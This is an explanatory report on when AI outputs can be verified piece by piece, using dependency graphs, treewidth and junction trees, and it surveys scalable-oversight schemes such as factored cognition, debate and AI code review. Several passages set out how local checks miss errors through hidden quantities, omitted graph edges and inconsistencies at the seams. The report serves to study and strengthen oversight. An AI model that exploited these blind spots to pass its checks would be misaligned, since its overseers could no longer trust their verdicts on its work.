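# Dependency structure as a predictor of whether AI outputs can be checked piece by piece

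## What does it mean to check an AI output piece by piece?

Checking an AI output piece by piece means dividing it into parts, judging each part with only a little of the rest in view, and combining those judgments into a verdict on the whole. In a holistic check, one person or another model reads everything and gives a single verdict. Auditors and code reviewers have long used both methods. The choice matters more now that models write proofs, programs and research reports too long for any one reader to examine closely. How well piecewise checking works seems to depend on how the output's parts rely on one another.

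### An analysis in eight claims

Suppose an education authority asks an AI system whether a tutoring programme raised pupils' test scores. The system reads a data file and writes a short analysis, which comes down to eight claims:

1. The file holds one row for each of 4,000 pupils, 2,000 of them in the programme.
2. After the removal of rows with no final score, 1,700 programme pupils and 1,900 others remain.
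3. Among those who remain, the two groups had the same average score before the programme began.
4. The programme pupils gained 6 points on average.
5. The other pupils gained 2 points on average.
6. The programme pupils gained 4 points more than the others.
7. The programme caused the extra gain.
8. At £200 a pupil, the programme costs £50 for each extra point.

A dependency graph represents each claim as a dot, called a node, and has a line, called an edge, between two claims wherever the correctness of one bears directly on the correctness of the other. Claim 2 depends on claim 1. Claims 3, 4 and 5 each depend on claim 2, because the system computed every average from the rows that remained. Claim 6 depends on claims 4 and 5, claim 7 on claims 3 and 6, and claim 8 on claim 7. The graph has nine of the 28 edges possible among eight claims, and no claim depends directly on more than two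 others.

In a local check, a judge looks at one claim and the few things it directly depends on. To check claim 6, the judge needs two numbers and a subtraction. To check claim 4, the judge needs the data file and the rule for removing rows, but none of the other averages. A piece's interface is what the judge must know about the other pieces to check that piece alone. For claim 6, the interface is just the two gains, 6 and 2.

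The aggregator is the rule that combines the eight verdicts into one. For the £50 figure, the natural rule is "all must pass", because claim 8 depends directly or indirectly on every other claim, and one error can make it wrong. An authority that only wanted to know which group gained more could use a laxer rule, because claims 3, 7 and 8 could all be wrong without changing that answer.

In the example, 300 programme pupils have no final score, compared with 100 of the others, and the analysis doesn't explain why. If the pupils who got least from the tutoring quit before the final test, the 6-point average overstates the programme's benefit and claim 7 may well be false. Yet every local check could pass, because the row counts and averages are right and the judge of claim 7 learns only that the groups started level and finished 4 points apart. The reason for the missing scores is a hidden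 quantity, meaning that correctness depends on it but the output doesn't state it. Someone reading the whole analysis might notice the drop from 2,000 to 1,700 and ask about it, but the judge of claim 7 can't unless somebody adds the drop-out figures to the interface.

### Four costs

Piecewise checking has four costs: splitting the output, checking each piece, checking that the pieces fit together, and combining the verdicts. For *n* pieces it saves work only if

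C(split) + C(piece 1) + … + C(piece *n*) + C(fit) + C(combine) < C(whole),

where C(whole) is the cost of a holistic check of about the same reliability. On a short output the right-hand side is small, and splitting probably does not pay. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, planted defects in human-annotated argument graphs of three to ten nodes and asked a model to review each graph whole. The reviewer caught 97% of circular chains of support, which nobody can find by looking at one node, and 96% of missing fields, which anybody can. The eight-claim analysis is about that size, so it serves better to illustrate piecewise checking than to justify it.

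Models make mistakes when they split an output into pieces and identify the dependencies, or edges, between them. When Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, asked a model to draw the graphs of 200 path puzzles directly, it got 136 right. It got 185 right when it only described the variables and constraints and an ordinary program drew the graphs. These puzzles have a correct graph to compare with, but for freer reasoning two models may disagree about the graph. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) reports that the graphs two models drew of the same reasoning tasks correlated at only 0.42 for width and 0.56 for number of steps. Part of the difficulty is that many links are implicit. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), the researchers showed GPT-4o how to add edges between claims that rely on each other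 without citing each other, but the model still sometimes returned graphs containing cycles. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that if a claim is divided into the wrong sub-claims, correct verdicts on every sub-claim can still produce a wrong verdict on the whole claim.

**Checking each piece.** Each piece is easier to check than the whole, but every additional check is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Suppose a judge correctly passes a sound claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If every claim must pass, a flawless eight-claim analysis is accepted with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With a hundred claims, the probability is under 1%. The reviewer model in the argument-graph study made mistakes even when judging whole graphs. It objected to 11 of the 112 correct ones, and on about 6% it changed its verdict when given the same graph again. Bąba and Chudziak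 recommend running exact programmatic checks first and using the model only for what no program can decide. The programmatic checks took about a millisecond each, compared with nearly three seconds for the model.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a series of small checks beats one large check for the same total effort. More checks make it harder for a false claim to survive, but they also leave less effort for each check and add chances of error, so the mental load of each check has to fall enough to make up for both. In their example of verifying a matrix product, five small randomised checks met the targets for false acceptance and false rejection, while multiplying the matrices out with the same effort did not. The loads in that example are assumed, and the paper's simulations involved no people, so the paper shows that small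 checks can become the better choice, but not at what point this happens for real reviewers.

Splitting may also help for a reason unrelated to load. A checker that starts afresh at the boundary between two pieces might repeat fewer of the writer's errors than a model rereading its own work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) relies on this assumption for one result and calls the assumption plausible but not established.

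Two pieces can each be correct and still not fit together, so the fit needs its own check. Suppose the judge of claim 4 treats a score of zero as a missing score and the judge of claim 5 treats it as a real one. Each average is correct under its own reading, but the subtraction in claim 6 compares unlike groups. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a large-scale example in *Danus*, a system in which several AI workers prove mathematical statements in parallel. A separate verifier judges each statement with its proof, keeping no memory between submissions. The system stores whatever passes as a "fact", along with the earlier facts its proof uses. One project produced 3,157 facts and 8,616 dependency edges, fewer than three per fact. The verifier almost never accepted a bad proof. But to turn the facts into a readable paper, the system had to compress steps and join statements that did not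 quite meet, so correct facts could yield an incorrect paper "with the errors at the seams". Liu and colleagues therefore send the finished manuscript back through the verifier as a whole. If it is too long, they cut it into self-contained parts, each with the results it relies on stated in full.

Code reviewers can also be given too little context. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code-reviewing model did significantly better when it could see the whole repository than when it saw only the changed lines. A change's interface can include distant parts of the program, even when the change is only a few lines long and seems like a natural piece to check.

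Combining the verdicts on individual pieces takes little computation, but choosing the right rule is difficult. *Graph of Verification* (2025), a method for checking model reasoning, accepts a chain of reasoning only if every unit passes. That rule suits a derivation, where one false step is enough to invalidate the conclusion, but it means spot checks can save little work. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that has to meet *J* requirements. If the schedule breaks just one, checking a randomly chosen requirement exposes the conflict with probability 1/*J*. With a hundred requirements, an organiser who wants a 95% chance of finding a single conflict has to check 95 of them.

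### Why oversight of AI needs smaller checks

The amount of work AI systems can produce grows with computing power, but the number of hours competent people can spend checking it does not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the share of AI work anyone can verify must therefore shrink. It also argues that using other models as checkers helps less than it appears to, because a checker with the same blind spots as the model that did the work will miss that model's errors. According to Trębacz, a model reviews every internal code change at OpenAI, which no human team could do, but the reviewer and the code writer are part of the same Codex model. Small checks partly address this problem. A person with an hour cannot audit a proof of several hundred pages, but can audit one lemma without trusting the model that wrote it.

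Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to supervise AI systems reliably when human attention is scarce or when the systems are better than their supervisors at the task. One family of answers is factored cognition, which LessWrong's *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. In its strict form, the people who solve or judge those tasks see very little of the surrounding context. The research organisation Ought tried this with human judges and got discouraging results.

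Recursive oversight repeatedly splits a hard evaluation question into easier ones, until people can supervise the smallest and recombine the answers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) classes iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as recursive oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. The judge only has to work through the points on which the debaters disagree, not the whole task.

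*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. OpenAI's code reviewer is not a counterexample, because it is a single model that comments on changes without debate or recursion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical.

### The hypothesis, and whether anyone has tested it

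All of these schemes assume that the work can be divided, and none would work equally well on every output. This report examines the hypothesis that piecewise checking is efficient and sound when dependencies are sparse and interfaces are narrow, but not when dependencies are dense. Dependencies are sparse when each piece rests directly on few others, and an interface is narrow when a judge needs to know little about those others. Piecewise checking is efficient if its four kinds of effort add up to less than a holistic check takes, and sound if the whole is correct whenever all the pieces pass. The tutoring analysis shows why the two conditions have to go together. Its graph is sparse, but the interface of claim 7 is narrow only because somebody left out the drop-out figures.

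*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) contains the theory closest to the hypothesis. Majumdar measures how much each word fragment of an output reveals about every other, given the prompt and the remaining fragments. In code, the strong links are mostly between neighbouring fragments, so a checker that reads the output as the model writes it can catch a mistake close to where it occurs. In a poem, whether a word is right depends on a rhyme or mood that may not have been written yet, and no such checker exists. The mathematics behind this explanation is weaker than the explanation itself. Majumdar proves that quality falls at most exponentially with length when links are short and at least exponentially when they are dense. But the definitions cap the fall at an exponential rate for any output, so the guarantee for short links also holds for dense ones. The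 links are also statistical associations between fragments of text, and these don't show whether one claim's correctness bears on another's.

No published study seems to have measured treewidth (roughly, how many pieces someone must hold in view at once) or a similar quantity on AI outputs and compared it with how well judges checked them. The closest work is about solving problems rather than checking AI outputs. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns logic puzzles into graphs, computes their treewidth, and shows the model only one tightly linked group of conditions at a time. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 49.3% to 58.1% and that of the weaker Llama 3 70B from 21.5% to 36.5%. The puzzles the models failed without this help tended to have both high treewidth and many groups. *REDSearcher* (2026) deliberately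 raises treewidth to make search questions harder.

These results about finding solutions don't apply directly to checking them. Anyone can verify a complete solution to such a puzzle by going through the conditions one at a time, however complex the graph, because the solution already includes the values that high treewidth makes hard to find. If structure also makes checking hard, it most likely does so when an output leaves out values that the judge must then reconstruct.

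Other studies of structure give reasons to be cautious about any single number. Hong and colleagues found that the graph of a problem's constraints helps to predict whether a model will answer correctly. Their predictor scored 0.73 and the best rival 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But they also describe two puzzles that have the same seven golfers and the same six clues, and that match on 40 of 41 structural measures. In the first, the question is who came last, which a clue gives directly. In the second, it is who came second to last. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered the first correctly ten times out of ten and never answered the second correctly.

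Length is the other confounder. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) recovered dependency graphs from six collections of recorded agent runs and tested whether they predict failure better than the size of the run alone. They did in three collections. In a preregistered control, Zhao then kept the number of earlier steps that each step relied on but shuffled which ones they were. The control could not distinguish the real graph from the shuffled one in any of the six collections. The test was blunt, because two of the four measures cannot change under that shuffle, but it means the study has not shown that the pattern of edges helps predict failure. Zhao also shows how a careless graph produces a spurious result. If every step is assumed to rely on all the earlier ones, a run of *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges, and any measure of its structure only measures its length.

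*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) extracted graphs of claims from models' reasoning on 21 kinds of grid puzzle. A puzzle program settled each verifiable claim exactly, so the shape of the graph could not make checking easier or harder. A direct test would have fallible judges check the same outputs whole and in pieces, and would measure whether treewidth predicts the difference between the two when length is held fixed. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence is indirect and has to come from the theory of graphical models, proof checking, software verification, step-by-step checking of model reasoning, the theory of debate, and experiments on judges who saw only part of the work.

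## What do treewidth, cutsets and junction trees measure?

Treewidth, cutsets and junction trees describe how far a graph is from being a tree and how much extra computation the difference requires. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so a calculation can deal with one node at a time and pass a short result to the next. Loops interfere with this, but in the 1980s researchers on probabilistic reasoning developed two exact methods for handling them. They either grouped nodes so that the groups formed a tree, or fixed the values of a few nodes so that the loops disappeared.

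### A ring of ten claims

Suppose an AI system writes a report on ten regional offices of a company, with one claim about each. Every office counts its "customers" by one of three definitions: everyone who has registered, everyone active in the past month, or everyone who has paid. The report doesn't specify which definition each office uses. Claim 1 introduces office 1. According to claims 2 to 9, offices 2 to 9 each have as many customers as the office before, to within 10%. According to claim 10, office 10 has as many as offices 9 and 1 combined, again to within 10%.

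The judge has the company's records and can work out any office's count under any definition. The judge wants to know whether some choice of definitions makes every comparison in the report true. Ten claims with three possible values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint combinations. If the report had stated its definitions, the judge would have needed to check only nine comparisons. Almost all of the work comes from reconstructing the definitions, which are hidden quantities.

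The dependency graph is a ring. Each claim has an edge to the one before it, and claim 10 also has an edge to claim 1.

### Separators, cutsets and tree decompositions

A separator is a set of nodes whose removal splits a graph into disconnected parts. Removing one claim from the ring leaves a connected path, but removing claims 1 and 6 separates claims 2 to 5 from claims 7 to 10. Once two judges agree on the definitions used by offices 1 and 6, they can check the two sides without speaking again, so any interface between them must cover at least a separator.

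A cutset is a set of nodes whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. A cycle is a route that returns to its starting point without repeating a node on the way. Any single claim is a cutset of the ring.

A tree decomposition covers a graph with overlapping groups of nodes and arranges the groups themselves in a tree. Bodlaender and Koster (2008), in *Treewidth Computations I. Upper Bounds*, give three conditions:

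1. Every node belongs to at least one group.
2. For every edge, some group contains both of its ends.
3. The groups that contain any given node form a connected part of the tree.

The third condition is the running intersection property, which requires that if two groups share a node, every group on the route between them contains it too. Without this, office 1 could be "registered" in one group and "paid" in a distant one, and nothing passed between the groups would reveal the conflict.

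A junction tree is a tree decomposition in which each group holds a table of the combinations of values its members can take, and neighbouring groups exchange summaries about the nodes they share. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1. A ring has treewidth 2, and a graph in which all *n* nodes have edges to each other has treewidth *n* − 1, because every decomposition must put them all in one group.

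### Building a junction tree

The construction goes back to *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, 1988). Exact probability calculations on large networks looked infeasible then, and expert systems mostly handled uncertainty in other ways. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter were working on a system for interpreting electrical recordings from muscles, and showed that exact calculation was practical if the network was sparse enough. Their network for a single muscle had 25 nodes. If each node had only two values, there would be more than 33 million joint combinations, but Frank Critchley, a statistician who commented in the published *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter*, counted only 1,161 independent numbers that anyone had to supply.

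Dependencies have a direction, since claim 10 relies on claim 9 and not the reverse. The first step drops the directions and adds an edge between any two nodes that a third relies on jointly. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter call adding these edges "marrying" the parents. In the ring, claim 10 relies on claims 9 and 1, so an edge is added between 9 and 1, because a judge has to consider all three definitions at once to tell whether office 10 matches the other two combined.

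F. P. Kelly pointed out in the same discussion that the edge added by marrying parents is unnecessary if the joint dependency splits into one factor for each parent. If claim 10 had compared office 10 with office 9 and, separately, with office 1, two pairwise checks would be enough.

Next, the algorithm eliminates the nodes one at a time. To eliminate a node, it records the node and its remaining neighbours as a group, adds an edge between any two of those neighbours that aren't already connected, and deletes the node. The added edges, called the "fill-in", represent indirect dependencies, because two claims that both constrain a third still constrain each other after the third is removed.

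In the ring, suppose the algorithm removes claim 10 first. Its neighbours are claims 9 and 1, which already have an edge, so the group is {1, 9, 10}. Claim 9 now has neighbours 8 and 1, so the algorithm records {1, 8, 9} and adds an edge between 8 and 1. It continues down to claim 4, which gives {1, 3, 4}, and the three remaining claims form the last group, {1, 2, 3}, for a total of eight groups of three. On other graphs, some recorded groups lie wholly inside others, and the algorithm drops them.

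Finally, the algorithm joins the groups into a tree. Here the tree is a chain from {1, 9, 10} to {1, 2, 3}, and neighbouring groups share two claims. Claim 1 appears in all eight groups, and every other claim appears in one group or in two adjacent ones, so the running intersection property holds.

In the tutoring analysis, the marrying step links claim 4 to claim 5 and claim 3 to claim 6, which raises the treewidth from 2 to 3. The largest group is then claims 2, 4, 5 and 6. But a judge would never need to think about those four claims together, because the analysis gives its row counts and averages.

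### Passing messages

Each of the eight groups has 3³ = 27 combinations. The judge starts at the end of the chain and checks, for each of the nine pairs of definitions that offices 1 and 9 might use, whether some definition for office 10 makes claim 10 true. The resulting table of nine yes-or-no answers is the message to the next group, {1, 8, 9}. For each pair of definitions for offices 1 and 8, the judge then checks whether some definition for office 9 makes claim 9 true and also has a "yes" in the message when paired with office 1's definition. The judge no longer needs to consider office 10, because the message contains everything about claim 10 that affects the remaining groups.

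After seven messages the judge reaches {1, 2, 3}. If any of its 27 combinations survives, the report can be true, and the judge can work back along the chain to recover a full set of definitions. Otherwise, the report is wrong whatever the offices meant. The judge has looked at 8 × 27 = 216 table entries instead of 59,049 combinations. For a ring of a hundred claims, the judge would look at 2,646 entries instead of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations.

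The same procedure computes probabilities if sums and products replace the yes-or-no answers. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, developed it for trees, with an example about a murder weapon and three suspects. Based on the testimony so far, the suspects have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being the last to hold the weapon. A fingerprint laboratory rates the match with each suspect at 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Multiplying the two lists gives 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, and scaling the products to add up to 100% gives 67.6%, 25.4% and 7.0%.

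Pearl keeps two numbers for every possible value of a node, one for the support from above it in the tree and one for the evidence from below. Keeping them separate allows a message to leave out whatever came from the node receiving it. Otherwise, the calculation would count the same evidence twice if the fingerprints changed the estimate of who the killer is and that new estimate was then used as fresh support for whose fingerprints they are. In a tree, keeping the two numbers separate is enough to prevent this, and new evidence reaches every node in time proportional to the length of the longest path.

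In a graph with loops, evidence can leave a node in one direction and return from another. Pearl warns that messages may then circulate indefinitely and fail to settle on the right answer. Kelly was less worried, noting that physicists and telephone engineers had often succeeded with approximations that iterate around long cycles. Such approximations are risky for a judge who needs a dependable verdict, and the junction tree avoids that risk by putting the loops inside the groups.

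### Fixing a few claims instead

Pearl's own exact method for loops was conditioning, which means fixing the values of some nodes, solving the tree that remains, and repeating this for every other value those nodes could have. Pearl compares it to ordinary reasoning by cases, in which someone simplifies a problem with an assumption and then checks what happens under the opposite assumption.

In the ring, the judge can assume that office 1 counts registered customers. Claim 2 then depends only on office 2, claim 10 depends on offices 9 and 10, and what remains is a path of nine claims. The path has eight neighbouring pairs with 3² = 9 combinations each, or 72 entries in all. The judge does this once for each of the three definitions that office 1 might use, so the total is 3 × 72 = 216 entries.

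The totals match because the two methods do the same arithmetic in a different order. Claim 1 is in every group of the junction tree, so fixing its value splits each table of 27 entries into three tables of nine. *Topological Parameters for Time-Space Tradeoff* (Dechter, 2013; first published in 1996) uses the ring as the standard case in which the two methods take equal time.

In general, for *n* nodes with *k* possible values each, treewidth *w* and a cutset of *c* nodes, the costs are roughly

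junction tree: *n* × *k*^(*w* + 1)

cutset: *k*^*c* × (cost of a tree) = *k*^*c* × *n* × *k*².

The exponents are what matter. Doubling the number of claims doubles the work, but raising the treewidth by one multiplies it by *k*.

| Dependencies among ten claims | Treewidth | Junction tree | Smallest cutset | Fixing the cutset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0 claims | 81 |
| Ring | 2 | 8 × 27 = 216 | 1 claim | 3 × 72 = 216 |
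| Every claim linked to every other | 9 | 1 × 59,049 | 8 claims | 6,561 × 9 = 59,049 |

If each of the ten claims interacts with every other, neither method saves any work. The junction tree has a single group containing all ten claims, and a cutset has to fix eight of them to remove the loops.

Counting edges would not predict how much computation is needed. Suppose a hundred claims form a ten-by-ten grid, with edges only between horizontal and vertical neighbours. The graph is sparse by ordinary standards, since it has 180 of the 4,950 possible edges and no claim has more than four neighbours. But its treewidth is 10, and with three values per claim the largest table has 3¹¹ = 177,147 entries. If a hypothesis about "sparse" dependencies concerns hidden values, "sparse" therefore has to mean something stricter than few edges per claim.

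### Time against memory

A graph's treewidth is at most one more than the size of its smallest cutset, but the cutset can be far larger than the treewidth. For example, suppose a report has twenty chapters, each a ring of ten claims, with a single edge from each chapter to the next, and each claim can take three values. The treewidth is 2, and a junction tree needs about 4,500 table entries. The smallest cutset has twenty claims, because it must break every ring, and their values can be combined in about 3.5 billion ways. Dechter notes a partial remedy, which is to treat each block (here, each chapter) separately, so that only the largest cutset within a block counts.

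In return, conditioning needs little memory. A junction tree has to store its messages, and each message has one entry for every combination of values in the separator between two groups. *Treedepth Inapproximability and Exponential ETH Lower Bound* (2025) notes that methods of this kind generally use about as much memory as time. Dechter gives a slightly tighter bound. If the calculation needs only one answer and discards each group after use, memory grows with the largest separator instead of the largest group. In the ring, a message has nine entries. A judge who has fixed claim 1 passes messages of three entries, keeps a note of which case is under way, and can forget everything else between cases. Separate judges could also take one case each.

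Junction trees and conditioning can be combined. Merging two groups that share a large separator removes the separator but creates a larger group, and conditioning can then be used within that group. For a network of eight variables, Dechter shows a choice between time *k*⁴ with memory *k*², and time *k*⁵ with memory proportional to the size of the network.

A companion study, *An Evaluation of Structural Parameters for Probabilistic Reasoning* (El Fattah and Dechter, 2013), measured these quantities on 11 benchmark electronic circuits. In one circuit with 196 variables, the largest group in the junction tree had 28 variables and the cutset had 83. If each variable takes two values, the largest table has about 268 million entries, and conditioning alone takes on the order of 10²⁵ steps. Combining the two methods reduced the largest separator from 23 variables to 6, but the number of variables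 to fix in any one group rose to 37.

The circuits also show that treewidth can be high even when most of a graph is easy, because it depends only on the largest group. In a circuit with 1,719 variables, the junction tree had 1,419 groups, of which 1,284 contained 14 variables or fewer. The largest contained 114. El Fattah and Dechter suggest using methods based on structure for the easy parts and other methods for the rest. Similarly, a checking process could split off the loosely connected parts of an output and have one judge read the densely connected remainder as a whole.

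More recent work combines the two ideas by fixing a few variables so that the rest of the problem has small treewidth but need not be a tree. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (Wietheger, 2026) studies this approach for deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Earlier efficient methods for finding such a set of variables required a structurally sparse formula, and the paper extends them to some dense but well-behaved formulas. So density alone doesn't prove that a problem has no efficient decomposition, although it makes one harder to find.

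### Finding the treewidth of a graph

The order of elimination determines how large the groups become. Suppose one claim in a report defines a term that twenty other claims use, and those twenty are otherwise unconnected. Eliminating the twenty claims before the definition gives groups of two. Eliminating the definition first links all twenty to each other and creates a group of 21. The treewidth is the size of the largest group, minus one, under the order that keeps that group smallest. Finding that order is NP-hard.

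Computing a graph's treewidth is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including finding a salesman's shortest tour or a large circle of mutual friends in a social network. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) puts the number of equivalent problems in the tens of thousands, and nobody knows an efficient method for any of them, or a proof that none exists. *Treewidth is NP-Complete on Cubic Graphs (and related results)* (2023) proves that the problem stays this hard even when every node has exactly three neighbours. *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (2024) also rules out a fast method for approximating treewidth arbitrarily closely, unless all these problems turn out to be easy. For any fixed width there is an algorithm whose running time grows only linearly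 with the size of the graph, but Bodlaender and Koster consider it useless in practice because the constant factor is enormous.

In practice people use rules of thumb. Min-degree eliminates the node with the fewest remaining neighbours, which keeps the next group small. Min-fill eliminates the node that requires the fewest new edges, which keeps later groups small. Bodlaender and Koster tested both on 1,200 random graphs built to have a known treewidth of 10 or 20. On graphs with 100 nodes and a treewidth of 10, min-fill found widths averaging between 10.5 and 10.8, and about 10.1 after a step that removed unnecessary edges. Min-degree was the fastest and did slightly better than min-fill before that step. An older rule, maximum cardinality search, averaged about 15 to 17 on the same graphs, and El Fattah and Dechter also found it much worse than min-degree on their circuits. The free Python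 library NetworkX includes min-degree and min-fill, so anyone with a dependency graph can get an estimate with a few lines of code.

These rules produce an actual decomposition, so the width they give can be higher than the graph's treewidth but never lower. A small width therefore proves that the graph splits well, while a large one may only mean that the rule chose a poor order.

Treewidth can often be computed exactly for graphs of moderate size. In *The PACE 2017 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge*, Dell, Komusiewicz and colleagues (2017) report on a programming contest with 100 hidden test graphs, half of which had a treewidth of 11 or less. The two best programs solved all of them, and the average graph took 12 seconds. One graph with 242 nodes took the winner 17 seconds, compared with 4,921 seconds for the previous year's winner. However, the organisers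 had trimmed the graphs to make them manageable. The full network behind the 242-node graph had 1,155 nodes, and the winning program in the contest for approximate answers ran for about seven days to establish that its treewidth was at most 51. Exact computation is probably feasible for a dependency graph with a few hundred claims, but a graph with thousands, like that of the *Danus* project, may allow only an estimate.

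### What the number leaves out

Treewidth depends only on the graph, not on the strength of each dependency, which Pearl stores separately in a table of conditional probabilities attached to the edges. Suppose the records show that office 1 is so small that its definition almost never affects claim 10. The ring still has treewidth 2, although a judge who ignored that edge and treated the claims as a path would rarely make a mistake. *A Scheme for Approximating Probabilistic Inference* (2013) develops methods that similarly give up some accuracy, for networks whose treewidth makes exact calculation impractical. Treewidth therefore tends to overstate how much work checking takes when many dependencies are weak and the judge can tolerate an occasional mistake.

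Treewidth counts nodes, not the values they can take. A separator with one node has two possible values if the node is a yes-or-no answer, but it can have many if the node is a database schema or the precise sense of a disputed word. When the number of values varies between nodes, *Approximation Algorithms for the Loop Cutset Problem* (2013) proposes weighting each node by the logarithm of that number, since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying possibilities. By this measure, fixing one claim with 1,000 possible readings takes more work than fixing six claims with three readings each, which have 729 combinations. For AI outputs, which are largely prose, the weighting seems at least as important as the treewidth, and it is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the readings a paragraph allows.

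Two people can also draw different but equally correct graphs of the same situation. Pearl gives the example of several coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. Listing the coins first produces a graph with only an arrow from each coin to the detector, while listing the detector first produces one in which every node has an edge to every other. Even the first graph is denser than it looks, because marrying the parents links all the coins. With twenty coins, the detector's table has 2²¹ entries, more than two million. Adding a variable after each coin that records whether any has landed heads so far replaces that table with 19 tables of eight entries, 152 in all. Pearl recommends auxiliary variables like these to turn a tangled network into a tree. A writer who gives subtotals, or who defines a term once instead of leaving each claim to imply it, does much the same for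 the judge. The treewidth of an output therefore depends partly on how its author presents it.

Outright errors in the graph are more serious. In the discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, A. R. Thatcher observed that their method assumes a network exists and is known. D. J. Hand thought that constructing the network was the most important part of building an expert system, and complained that the paper barely touched on it. Experts drew the networks in medicine, but the graph of a model's reasoning is usually drawn by another model, and the two models that did this in *Beyond Context Length* agreed only loosely.

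An unnecessary edge can waste effort by enlarging a group, but the answer stays correct. A missing edge makes the output look easier to check than it is. If the graph omits the edge between claims 10 and 1, the ring becomes a path and its treewidth appears to be 1. The judge of claim 10 may then assume whatever definition for office 1 makes the claim true, while the judge of claim 2 assumes a different one. Both claims pass, and the whole report can pass even if no single set of definitions makes it true.

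## When do correct pieces guarantee a correct whole?

If an output states every value its claims rely on, and each requirement involves only a few of those values, a judge can check the requirements one at a time, whatever the treewidth of the dependency graph. If the ring report had stated its definitions, a judge could have checked it by looking up the ten offices' counts and making one comparison for each claim except the first, which only introduces office 1. If every office had to match every other, the treewidth would be 9, but the judge would still have only 45 pairs of counts to compare.

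Computer scientists call such problems constraint satisfaction problems. Marx (2021), in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, defines one by a set of variables, a set of values they can take, and a list of constraints, each of which specifies the combinations of values allowed for some of the variables. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints hold. Treewidth measures how hard it can be to find a solution, so it matters to a judge only when the judge must do some of the searching.

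Judges may have to search for values that the output leaves out, as the ring report left out its definitions. They may also miss a conflict if they tell each other only that their claims could be right, because two of them may have assumed different definitions for the same office. And the author may claim that no fault exists anywhere, for example that no sequence of requests to a website exposes another customer's data. A single sequence could disprove this claim but not prove it, so the author has no short list of values to write down.

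### Three claims that cannot all be true

Suppose a report on a shop makes three claims: sales and stock control use different price lists, stock control and accounts use different price lists, and accounts and sales use different price lists. The shop has only two lists, old and new, and the report doesn't specify which department uses which. Any two of the claims can be true together. For example, if sales and accounts use the old list and stock control uses the new one, both claims about stock control are true. But all three claims can't be true together, because three departments can't all use different lists when there are only two. Three judges who each saw only one claim, or only two, would all answer that what they saw could be true.

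*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses an equivalent example to show that comparing claims in pairs can't establish that a whole set is consistent. The general version has *N* items, *N* − 1 labels, and a claim for each pair of items that their labels differ. With five departments and four price lists, there are ten claims, which can't all be true. Any nine of them can be true together, because the two departments in the omitted claim can share a list while the other three take one each, so a judge who read only those nine would have no reason to object.

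A long ring can hide a conflict just as well. Suppose a hundred departments are arranged in a ring, each using either the old list or the new one, and each pair of neighbours is claimed to use the "same" list or "different" lists. All hundred claims can be true only if an even number of them are "different". Any 99 can be true together, but changing a single "same" to "different" changes whether all hundred can be, which is the highest possible sensitivity to error. Yet this ring has a treewidth of only 2, and one judge could check whether the claims are consistent by assuming that the first department uses the old list and following the claims round. A low treewidth therefore limits how much information judges have to pass to each other to reach a sound combined verdict, but it doesn't make their isolated verdicts trustworthy.

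He and colleagues built QXR, a procedure that accounts for conflicts of this kind. It queries a model about whether a set of claims is consistent and, if not, splits the set in two. When each half is consistent alone but the two together are not, the conflict must involve claims from both halves, so QXR keeps one half in the set being checked while it narrows down the other. Finding a conflict among *k* claims out of *N* takes on the order of *k* log *N* queries. QXR then deletes a small number of claims, enough to break every conflict it has found.

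QXR was compared with asking the same model to pick out the largest consistent subset in one go. On sets of about 28 claims from the fact-checking collection VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the claims it should have kept when it judged the whole set at once, and 96% with QXR. On another collection, FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without QXR. These results show that models tend to delete too much when they judge about thirty claims at once. Because every contradiction in the VitaminC sets was between two claims, the results don't show whether a model would notice a conflict that appears only among three or more.

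### When pairwise agreement is enough

Some structures rule out such hidden conflicts. The theorem that identifies them assumes that each judge returns a table of all the combinations of hidden values that would make its piece correct, rather than just a "yes". Two tables agree if they allow exactly the same combinations of values for the quantities they share. A set of tables is globally consistent if each one can be produced exactly by deleting columns from a single master table over all the quantities.

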